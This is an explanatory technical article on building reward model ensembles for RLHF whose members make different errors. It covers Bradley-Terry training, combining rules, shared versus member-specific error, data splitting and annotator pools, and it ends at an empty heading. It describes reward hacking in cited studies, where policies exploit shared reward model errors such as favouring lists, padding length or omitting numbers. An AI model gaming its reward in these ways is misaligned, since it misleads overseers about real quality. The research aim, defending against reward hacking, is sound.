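# Training Reward Model Ensembles Whose Members Disagree Usefully

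## What disagreement among reward models can and cannot do

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models because asking a person to rate every response in a training run would cost far too much. But the scores are sometimes wrong, and a language model that trains on them for long enough drifts towards responses whose scores are too high. A common defence is a reward model ensemble, in which several reward models, called members, score the same response. Developers hope that when one member scores a response too high, the others will not.

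Useful disagreement depends on the ensemble's members making different mistakes. Members that share their data and base model often make the same ones, so developers have looked for ways to make members differ. Some of these differences help a great deal, some have no effect, and some make the ensemble worse.

### From preference pairs to reward hacking

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses. For a prompt x, an annotator (a person, or sometimes another AI model) reads two responses and labels the better one y⁺ and the worse one y⁻. The developer then takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a "scalar head", which outputs a single number r(x, y). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) uses this method, which is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning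 from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to RLHF.

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the annotator's choices:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one the annotator prefers. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred response, y⁺, above that of the other, y⁻.

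The policy is the language model that the developer wants to improve, and there are two usual ways to optimize it against the reward model. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score; the policy itself does not change. In reinforcement learning it does change: an algorithm adjusts the policy, step by step, to maximize

average r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

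where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they began, and λ sets the price of moving. Best-of-n stays close to home by this measure. Even at n = 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues could afford, the divergence is only about 8.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information).

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a reward model by exploiting the model's errors rather than by producing better outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the gold model's labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell,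 while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β.

More preference data delays the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score it reached grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over the range tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, √(log M) grows by only 40%. The paper's theory also predicts that the safe KL divergence grows with log M, so a policy whose divergence grows faster than that risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The experiments used best-of-n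 and a reweighting of samples that imitates reinforcement learning; they did not train a policy. The small gain from 500 times more data helps explain why people would rather get more out of the data they have by training several reward models on it.

### Combining the scores

Suppose that four members score two answers to the same prompt. A sound answer gets 1.2 from every member. A padded answer, whose true quality is 0, gets 2, 2, 2 and 0, so three members overestimate it and one scores it correctly. The simplest rule takes the mean, and the padded answer wins, 1.5 to 1.2. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean does not stop a policy from exploiting a single faulty member if the fault is large enough. A second rule takes the minimum, and the sound answer wins, 1.2 to 0. The minimum protects against overestimates as long as one member does not overestimate, but it is very cautious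 everywhere else. A third rule takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores. With a multiple of 1, the padded answer drops to 0.63 and the sound one stays at 1.2. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance instead, which penalizes large spreads more and small ones less.

### Shared and member-specific error

The padded answer lost because one member scored it correctly. Had all four given it a 2, it would have won under every rule. To see how much an ensemble can do in general, it helps to split each member's error in two, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do. Write the error of member j on a response as

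eⱼ = c + uⱼ

Here c is the shared error, the same for all members, and uⱼ is the member-specific error, which is independent of c and of the other members' errors. Both average out to zero over the responses to a prompt. With J members, the error of the mean score is c plus the average of the J values of uⱼ. Averaging shrinks the second part and leaves the first alone:

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

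Disagreement is the spread of the members' scores on a response, once their scales match; here it is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Each member's score contains the true quality, c and uⱼ. The first two are the same for everybody and cancel when the mean is subtracted, so only the member-specific part is left:

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

The two formulas have different ingredients, and that is the heart of the matter. Three cases with J = 4 show what follows.

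| Case | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of one member | Disagreement | Error variance of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Noise added to each member | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shared error turned into member-specific error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

Adding noise doubles the disagreement and makes the ensemble worse. Turning shared error into member-specific error raises disagreement slightly less, but cuts the ensemble's error variance almost in half without making any member more accurate. Someone who looked only at the disagreement column would choose the noisy ensemble, which is the worst of the three.

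When the error is normally distributed and independent of true quality, the simplest case, Gao and colleagues give the share of the score gain from selection that is real improvement as Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the variance of quality is 1, about 62% of the gain is real at the starting point, 57% with the added noise and 75% after the conversion. These figures are somewhat optimistic. In this simple case true quality can only rise with the score, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so real errors must be more harmful than independent normal noise.

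In every row of the table, the ensemble's error variance equals one member's error variance minus the disagreement. This is a case of a more general identity, used in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), in which an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus their diversity. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives a similar result for many kinds of loss, with diversity again subtracted from the other terms. More disagreement lowers the ensemble's loss if the members' average loss stays the same, but it seldom does when they are pushed to disagree. Abe and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers, many with an extra term that rewarded or punished diversity. Rewarding diversity helped ensembles of very small networks but consistently hurt ensembles of larger ones, because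 large networks are already right and confident on most inputs, where they can differ only by getting worse. Image classification is very different from reward hacking, and nothing in those experiments was searching for the networks' errors, but the larger networks showed the same effect as the noise row of the table.

Adding members doesn't reduce the shared error either. At the starting point, going from 4 members to 100 lowers the ensemble's error variance from 0.625 to 0.505, and no number of members takes it below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab express the same limit as an effective number of members, the number of fully independent members that would do equally well. For four members at the starting point, that number is 1.6. They measured about 1.5 for a panel of four real reward models. That figure may be too low, since they measured errors against another learned model and any noise in that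 model looks exactly like shared error, but even a generous correction would probably leave it well short of four.

The shared errors are also easy to recognize once a policy has exploited them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies against ensembles of five reward models. The members came from separate pretraining runs, which made these the most varied ensembles they had. About 8% of the responses in their dialogue data were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the members had learned from preferences between summaries. When the members had been trained to check factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers (a summary that makes few claims contains few mistakes). In each case, all the members rewarded the change.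 Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy far from the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

These were small models, with reward models of 770 million parameters in this part of the work, but the same pattern has appeared since. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the combined judgement of several language models. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved for a while and then declined as the ensemble's reward kept increasing. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

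A more cautious way of combining scores does not help against shared error either. A shared error of +2 raises both the mean and the minimum by 2 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The choice of rule should therefore matter mainly when member-specific error is large, and the experiments roughly agree. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their training labels, the mean led to reward hacking under best-of-n, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences, found small differences between rules. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the cautious rules were slightly ahead only for smaller reward models on one task. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on GSM8K, choosing the best of 32 responses with up to five members, and could not distinguish any of them from the plain mean on the quality of the chosen response.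 Their test was weak because the model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of the problems. The five members together did choose slightly better responses than single members.

### Useful disagreement

Disagreement among reward models is useful when it separates exploiting responses from good ones because at least one member scores the exploiting response correctly. The members therefore have to disagree on exploiting responses and agree or nearly agree on good ones. If they disagree about everything, their disagreement can't distinguish the two.

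A bad member shows why the second demand matters. In the earlier example, the padded answer scored 2, 2, 2 and 0. If the fourth member is replaced with one so poor that it gives 0 to everything, the padded answer's scores and the disagreement on it stay the same, but the sound answer now gets 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0. The sound answer's mean minus one standard deviation falls to 0.38, below the padded answer's 0.63, so the padded answer ranks higher. Under the minimum, the two tie at 0. The new member scores the padded answer correctly only by luck, and because it gives the sound answer the same score, it can't steer a policy toward either one.

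Differences of taste among members cause harm that is harder to notice. Suppose two members score a good but terse answer at 1.6 and two score it at 0.8 because they weigh brevity differently. Neither pair is wrong about its quality. The mean is 1.2, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers the score to 0.8, so the answer loses to a duller one that all four members score at 0.9. A policy trained on such scores learns to avoid anything on which members could reasonably differ, including much of what makes answers good.

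If one member's scores spread twice as widely as the others', that member has extra weight in the mean and inflates the standard deviation, even if its preferences are identical to theirs. As a routine correction, Afrin and Shihab subtract an offset from each member's scores and divide by a scale factor, estimating both on data kept separate from training, search and final evaluation. They also warn that replacing scores with ranks does not by itself make them safe to add up.

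The variances in the worked cases are averages over a whole collection of responses, but a policy under optimization does not sample evenly from that collection. Even in an ensemble with the excellent figures of the third case, the members could still share an error that the policy finds. Disagreement would stay low on responses with that error, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal it.

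### The constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free

One more harmless difference needs a repair of its own, because it comes from the training loss itself. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Add a constant C(x) to both scores and the gap is what it was:

(r(x, y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + C(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The loss is therefore the same for every choice of C(x), and the constant can be different for every prompt. This hardly matters with a single reward model, since the constant shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally and leaves their order the same. It does matter when members of an ensemble have different constants. Suppose member A scores two responses 6 and 4, while member B scores them −5 and −4. The minimum is B's score for both, and the same will be true of every ordinary response to this prompt. The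 ensemble then effectively uses only B, and the difference in constants makes A and B seem to disagree strongly about every response. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the median and the minimum are meaningless under these conditions. The mean can still be used to compare responses to the same prompt, because the average of the constants is also a constant.

Their correction adds a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two rewards:

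loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where η is a small positive number. To see why this works, write the two scores as m + g/2 and m − g/2, with m the midpoint and g the gap. The first term depends only on g. The sum of the scores is 2m, so the penalty is 4ηm², which is smallest at m = 0 and does not involve g. For a single pair, then, the penalty fixes the level and leaves the preference alone. Reward models that learn from ratings of individual responses, such as labels for toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free constant and do not need the correction.

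With the midpoint set to zero, a score of 0 means "about as good as the training responses to this prompt". Members trained on the same pairs will have roughly the same zero point. If one member was trained on two strong responses to a prompt and another on two weak ones, their zero points will probably differ, and some of the false disagreement will return. Matching the members' overall scales does not remove it, as Afrin and Shihab note, because the offset varies from prompt to prompt. In best-of-n, the offset is easy to remove by subtracting each member's average over the n responses from that member's scores.

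In practice the correction is a single setting, `center_rewards_coefficient`. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, recommends a value of 0.01. The documented default is off, which is reasonable for someone training one reward model, but someone who plans to train four and take the minimum could easily omit the correction by mistake.

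## Varying the seeds and the preference data

The easiest way to build an ensemble is to run the same fine-tuning job several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of the scalar head and the order of the training comparisons; the base model, data and settings stay the same. To make the members differ more, a developer can also train each one on a different part of the preference data. This requires no new labels, but each member learns from fewer comparisons.

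### What different seeds achieve

The main evidence on seed-only ensembles comes from Coste and colleagues, who used Gao and colleagues' design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. Each of the five ensemble members trained on all of these choices. Most runs used members with 44 million parameters, and some used 7 million or 1.3 billion. Human annotators often agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a random 25% of the labels flipped.

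With best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single members when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero, so win rates are clearer. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single member's choice on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule combined the members' scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

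In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. Stopping it with a single reward model required a KL penalty twenty times as large, and the policy improved much less. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little.

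Some of the disagreement in these ensembles was probably useful. When a policy was trained on the mean score of members trained on noisy labels, the variance of their scores on its responses grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some members overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. The members also differed in how easily best-of-n could exploit them, and their validation loss did not predict this. In one ensemble, the member with the highest loss showed no reward hacking, while others with lower losses did. Keeping only the member with the lowest validation loss could easily have meant keeping an exploitable one.

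The noisy condition probably makes the seed-only ensemble look better than it would with human labels, though, because the flipped labels match the amount of human disagreement but not its pattern. Random flips have no consistent bias, so chance partly decides which false lessons a member retains, and some of the resulting error is specific to that member. Human mistakes often share a bias, for example towards longer answers, and every member that learns from those labels will learn the same bias.

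Seeds still produce some variety in more recent reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten identically trained models that gave different scores to the same responses from RewardBench, a standard test set. Part of that spread may come from a harmless constant added to all of a model's scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix. The spread was calculated from scores of single responses, and the constant would cancel out in the gap between two.

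### Bootstrapping and disjoint splits

Varying only the seed does little to keep members from sharing errors caused by chance flaws in the dataset. If the dataset has only three comparisons about tax law and annotators happened to prefer a wrong answer in each, every member learns from all three. Members trained on different comparisons are less likely to share that error.

Suppose a developer has 60,000 comparisons and wants five members. In bootstrapping, also called bagging, the developer draws a comparison at random for the first member, puts it back, and repeats this until there have been 60,000 draws. The chance that a given comparison never comes up is

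(1 − 1/60,000)^60,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368

so the member gets about 63.2% of the comparisons, or 37,900, many of them more than once. The developer then does the same for the other four members. Because the draws are independent, the chance that two members both have a given comparison is 0.632², or about 0.40, and any two members share about 24,000 comparisons.

A simpler method is to flip a coin for each comparison and each member. On heads, the comparison counts double in that member's training loss, and on tails it is left out. Doubling keeps the total weight near 60,000. Each member learns from about 30,000 comparisons, and any two share about 15,000. The coin flips have to stay fixed throughout training. If the developer flipped again for every pass through the data, each member would have seen about 97% of the comparisons after five passes, and little of the intended difference would remain.

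For disjoint splits, the developer shuffles the 60,000 comparisons and deals them out like cards, 12,000 to each member.

| Method | Distinct comparisons per member | Shared by any two members | Missed by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Bootstrap | 37,900 | 24,000 | 400 |
| Weights of 0 or 2 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 1,900 |
| Disjoint splits | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |

A gentler version gives every comparison a random weight that is almost never exactly zero. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, draw these weights from a Dirichlet distribution because they expect a neural network to learn better when no example is missing. About a tenth of the comparisons still get less than a tenth of the average weight.

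### What the extra diversity costs

A small calculation shows what a developer gains and loses. It includes only the error that comes from having a limited sample of comparisons. We call the variance of this error v for a model trained on all 60,000 comparisons, and we assume it is inversely proportional to the amount of data, as in simple statistical models.

| Method | Error variance of one member | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean of five |
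|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | v | 0 | v |
| Bootstrap, or weights of 0 or 2 | 2v | 0.8v | 1.2v |
| Disjoint splits | 5v | 4v | v |

With disjoint splits, each of the five members has a fifth of the data and an error variance of 5v. Their errors are independent, so averaging divides the variance by five, to v. With weights of 0 or 2, each member has half the data and an error variance of 2v. Half of this variance comes from errors the members share because their data overlap, and averaging cannot reduce it. Averaging shrinks the other half to 0.2v. The bootstrap gives the same figures even though its members are trained on more distinct comparisons, because the repeats make the weights uneven.

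The mean is not more accurate in any of these cases than a single model trained on all the data, so a developer who plans to use the mean has no reason to split the data. Splitting produces disagreement that shows where the data were too thin to settle the answer. This is useful only if the developer then uses the disagreement, for example by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty.

Having less data may hurt real reward models less than this calculation implies. If the √(log M) trend that Aouad and colleagues found applies here, the best gold score is only about 8% lower with a reward model trained on 12,000 comparisons than with one trained on 60,000, and about 3% lower with one trained on 30,000.

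Experiments with image classifiers are less encouraging for bagging. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) compared it with random initialization. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a single network was right 77.1% of the time. An ensemble of four bagged networks reached 78.4%, and four trained on all the data from different random initializations reached 80.7%. To find out why bagging did worse, Lee and colleagues trained networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the original set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they attributed the gap to the missing data. They also measured how often at least one network was right, which is close to what useful disagreement requires. On CIFAR-10 this was 89.9% with either method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 75.5% with bagging and 78.6% with random initialization.

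Missing data may not be the whole explanation. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found that bootstrapping had no benefit over simpler baselines. In *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), bagging made the ensembles worse in every experiment. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, had already trained every network on the full dataset, and Coste and colleagues cite them as the reason for doing the same with reward models.

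Bagging works best for learners that change a lot when the data change a little, such as decision trees. Large neural networks already vary with the seed. Jain and Bates split the uncertainty of image and other classifiers into a part from resampling the data and a part from randomness in training, and found that randomness in training contributed more. In reward model ensembles, the members start with identical weights except in the scalar head, so seeds might produce less variety and the choice of data might matter more.

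### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving tested bootstrapping on reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They used small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and human choices between two summaries of the same text. For each ensemble member, they copied the pretrained weights, randomly re-initialized the final layer, gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, and fine-tuned the whole network.

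They first tried the ensemble in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. If members disagree most where they know least, labels for those comparisons should be especially informative. A 417-million-parameter model repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and learned from the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways to choose:

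- take the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most;
- pick a member at random and follow its scores (Thompson sampling);
- take the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to a coin flip.

None of them was significantly better than choosing at random.

This could have happened even with good uncertainty estimates, for instance if all the comparisons were about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human labels and used it to label the training data for new ensembles. They knew the oracle's exact probability for every comparison, so they could calculate an ensemble's error on each one. They ranked the comparisons by error and by disagreement. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.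 Bootstrapping raised the correlation slightly, but the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves members little room to differ. A test could train two ensembles on the same comparisons, one from a single pretrained model and the other from several separately pretrained models of the same size and design. If the explanation is right, the correlation between disagreement and error should be clearly higher in the second ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues later built ensembles of both kinds to study reward hacking.

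Gleave and Irving also extrapolated from their results that thousands of members might be enough, and suggested ways to make ensembles of that size practical, such as fine-tuning only the bias terms of each network. Training such an ensemble would test whether size can make up for similarity among the members, but not whether pretraining caused that similarity.

The correlation of 0.36 was measured on ordinary summaries that had not been optimized to exploit the ensemble, so it is compatible with the increase in disagreement that Coste and colleagues saw during reinforcement learning. Disagreement between members may be a poor guide to which ordinary comparisons they have misjudged and still increase on the strange responses that a policy finds. The task was also narrow, as Gleave and Irving point out, and random selection may be hard to beat when all the examples are summaries. Work on active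 learning for preference data has continued with other kinds of model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network, which represents a distribution of possible reward functions.

### Two models from separate halves of the data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained policies against a model from the first half and scored those policies with reward models trained on the second, whereas Gleave and Irving did not optimize a policy against their ensembles. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the largest were far bigger than any in the other experiments here.

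Early in training, the two scores agreed closely. Later they diverged in every run, and the model from the second half gave the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Subtracting the second model's score from the first's cancels true quality and shared error, leaving u₁ − u₂, the difference between the models' member-specific errors. Training rewards the policy for responses with a high u₁ but has no direct effect on u₂, so the gap grows as the policy exploits errors specific to the first model. A small gap is not evidence of safety, because the policy may be exploiting the shared error. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because both models may fail in correlated ways.

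The result is encouraging for ensembles of such models, because a second member trained on different data would have given a lower score to at least some of what the policy learned. It is less clear how much of this effect came from the data. A second model trained on the same half with a different seed might also have scored the policy lower, and the experiment as described does not include that comparison.

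### Why random subsets share a bias

A random subset of the preference data has nearly the same biases as the full set. Suppose that annotators preferred the longer answer in 65% of the 60,000 comparisons. In a random subset of 12,000, the figure will almost always be between 64% and 66%. All five members, each trained on such a subset, will then learn nearly the same reward for length and score padded answers too highly.

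A bias can also come from one part of a dataset and still reach every member. *RM-R1* (2025) reports a flaw in the Skywork collection of 80,000 comparisons. About 30% of the collection came from a single source, mostly mathematics and code, and in that part the rejected responses consistently contained a stray formatting token that the preferred ones lacked. A model could get all those pairs right by looking for the token. Five random splits would each contain about 4,800 of these pairs, whereas a split by source would keep them out of most members' training data. Researchers can delete the bad data once they know about such a flaw, as *RM-R1* did, so the reason to split by source is to limit the effect of flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

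### Splitting the data on purpose

Splitting the data deliberately can keep the whole ensemble from learning the same shortcut (a surface feature that predicts the label without being the reason for it) if the shortcut is common in some members' data and absent from others'. There is some evidence that shortcuts vary by topic. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface patterns in different parts of a preference dataset. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied a response's odds of being preferred by about 23. In the part on factual accuracy, the strongest sign of a preferred response was section headings, which multiplied the odds by 2.8.

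Leaving a different topic out of each member's data is probably better than giving each member a single topic. A member trained only on comparisons about code will score poems badly and disagree with the others about good ones. With five topics of equal size, leaving one out means that each member trains on 48,000 comparisons, any two share 36,000, and a shortcut found in only one topic is missing from one member's data. That member may still score the topic it missed less accurately than the others do, which will cause some false alarms.

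Splitting the data by the source of the responses is the variant that has come closest to being tested recently. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round they collected new comparisons between the current policy's responses, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again. One version combined the reward models from all the rounds, so each member had learned from a different policy's responses. Another pooled the comparisons from all the rounds and trained a single model on them.

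Pooling worked best. With 70-million-parameter models, the mean of the ensemble was not significantly better than the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, both the mean and the minimum came close to pooling by the fourth round. This roughly fits the calculation for disjoint splits, in which an ensemble trained on divided data is no more accurate than a single model trained on all of it. Wolf and colleagues were looking for the best way to reuse old data, though, not trying to break a shortcut. The policies in successive rounds came from the same base model, so their responses may have shared many quirks.

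A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can balance it in one member's data. In the example above, 39,000 comparisons favour the longer answer and 21,000 favour the shorter one. Keeping all 21,000 that favour the shorter answer and a random 21,000 that favour the longer one gives a balanced set of 42,000, which is more distinct comparisons than a bootstrap sample contains. Length predicts the preferred answer much less well in this set, so a member trained on it should score a padded answer lower than the other four do. Taking the minimum or penalising variance would make much better use of that one lower score than taking the mean would.

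Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and a length-balanced dataset overstates how often people prefer the shorter answer. Training four of the five members on the original data preserves what they learn about useful detail, but the ensemble will then disagree about some answers that are long for good reason. Balancing the data for all five is better if length is only a shortcut.

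Balancing can also fail to remove the shortcut. One subset examined in *UNMASK* was built to be length-neutral, yet longer responses still had about twice the odds of being rejected. A policy that can no longer gain from one shortcut may also find another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on exploits that a policy had discovered in counselling and creative writing. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on test data (78.6% against 78.5%), and reward hacking still occurred.

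No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine whether splitting the preference data by topic, or including a length-balanced member, makes an ensemble of reward models harder to exploit. Recent work on shortcuts tends to repair a single model instead. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) leaves a method with several reward models out of its comparisons because of the cost. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models but lists ways to make them more diverse as future work.

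A fair test of splitting the data by topic would need two baselines. One is an ensemble that varies only the seed, which would show whether splitting is worth the lost data. The other is an ensemble trained on random subsets of the same size, which would show whether the choice of split matters. If the topic split did no better than random subsets, it would have broken no shortcut. Splits by annotator need the same baselines, but they are harder to test because annotators differ in taste as well as in their mistakes.

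## Using different annotators and sources of feedback

A developer can train each ensemble member on the choices of a different group of people, such as doctors for one member and ordinary crowdworkers for another, instead of splitting the data at random, which gives every member labels from the same kind of annotator. The member trained on doctors' choices may then score a false medical claim correctly when the other does not. But the two will also disagree about length, tone and format, where neither group is wrong. Before taking the minimum score or penalizing variance, the developer needs to know whether the members disagree because one is wrong or because the groups have different preferences.

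### Building the pools

An annotator pool is the group of people whose labels train one member. Developers can recruit pools by expertise or by background, such as country or age, or they can recruit similar people and give each pool different instructions. They should assign prompts to the pools at random. If doctors label only medical prompts and crowdworkers label the rest, developers can't tell whether differences between the pools' labels come from the annotators or from the prompts.

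All the pools also label a common set of pairs, perhaps 2,000, and at least two people from each pool label every pair. Some annotators label some of these pairs again a few weeks later, because people often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who compared the same two responses twice preferred the same one 68.0% of the time, over 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If a person picks their usual side with probability q, their choices in two sessions match with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 68% corresponds to q = 0.8. At that q, two people with identical views would also agree only 68% of the time.

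A real difference between pools produces more disagreement than this noise does. For a given pair, let p_A be the probability that an annotator from pool A prefers the first response, and p_B the same for pool B. Two annotators from pool A disagree with probability d_AA = 2p_A(1 − p_A), and d_BB is the same for pool B. One annotator from each pool disagree with probability d_AB = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A). Then

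d_AB − (d_AA + d_BB)/2 = (p_A − p_B)²

Suppose annotators disagree 30% of the time within each pool and 34% of the time across pools. The average squared difference between the pools' preference rates is then 0.04, so the rates typically differ by about 20 percentage points. The standard error on the extra 4 percentage points of disagreement is less than one point with 2,000 common pairs but about two points with 200, so a small common set could easily miss a difference of this size.

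The MultiPref dataset has almost this design, with two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeling each of 10,461 comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of them, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because two pools with identical views would still choose opposite winners on about 11% of such comparisons if each annotator picked the more commonly preferred response 80% of the time.

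After collecting the labels, the developer fine-tunes one member per pool from the same base model. The developer then needs to match the members' scales, because the Bradley-Terry loss produces larger score gaps for more consistent pools. If 90% of a pool prefers a response, the gap that minimizes the loss is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a second pool has the same preferences but a fifth of its labels are random clicks, the 90% becomes 82% and the gap shrinks to 1.5. The developer therefore rescales the second member's scores, using common pairs kept out of training.

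### Values, knowledge and carelessness

Annotator pools can disagree because they have different values or knowledge, or because some annotators were careless. Only differences in knowledge directly help catch errors. Differences in values cause disagreement even about good answers, and carelessness can cause disagreement about any answer.

Most disagreement between annotators seems to come from taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed on in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several labels per pair. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44%, format in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one valid reading in 20% and 22%. These disagreements were between individuals. Pools of annotators recruited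 for their expertise should disagree more often because of differences in knowledge. Training annotators does not remove differences of taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators found it hard to decide which response was better when the responses differed subtly in tone.

Filters can remove some careless judgements, but inconsistency remains. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports dropping 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behaviour. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors, but keeps differences of degree, such as whether the worse response in a pair is "normal" or "bad". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of bad annotators to exclude.

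Careless errors can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. For instance, tired annotators in every pool might start choosing whichever answer looks more thorough, which would add to the shared error.

The developer can use the common set to help distinguish disagreements due to knowledge from those due to values. The developer shows annotators in one pool the other pool's reasons and asks them to label the pair again. A crowdworker who learns that a claim is false will usually change their label, while one who likes a warm tone will probably still like it. Some people will defer to experts even on matters of taste, so the developer should also ask annotators why they changed their minds.

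### What the minimum does in two disputes

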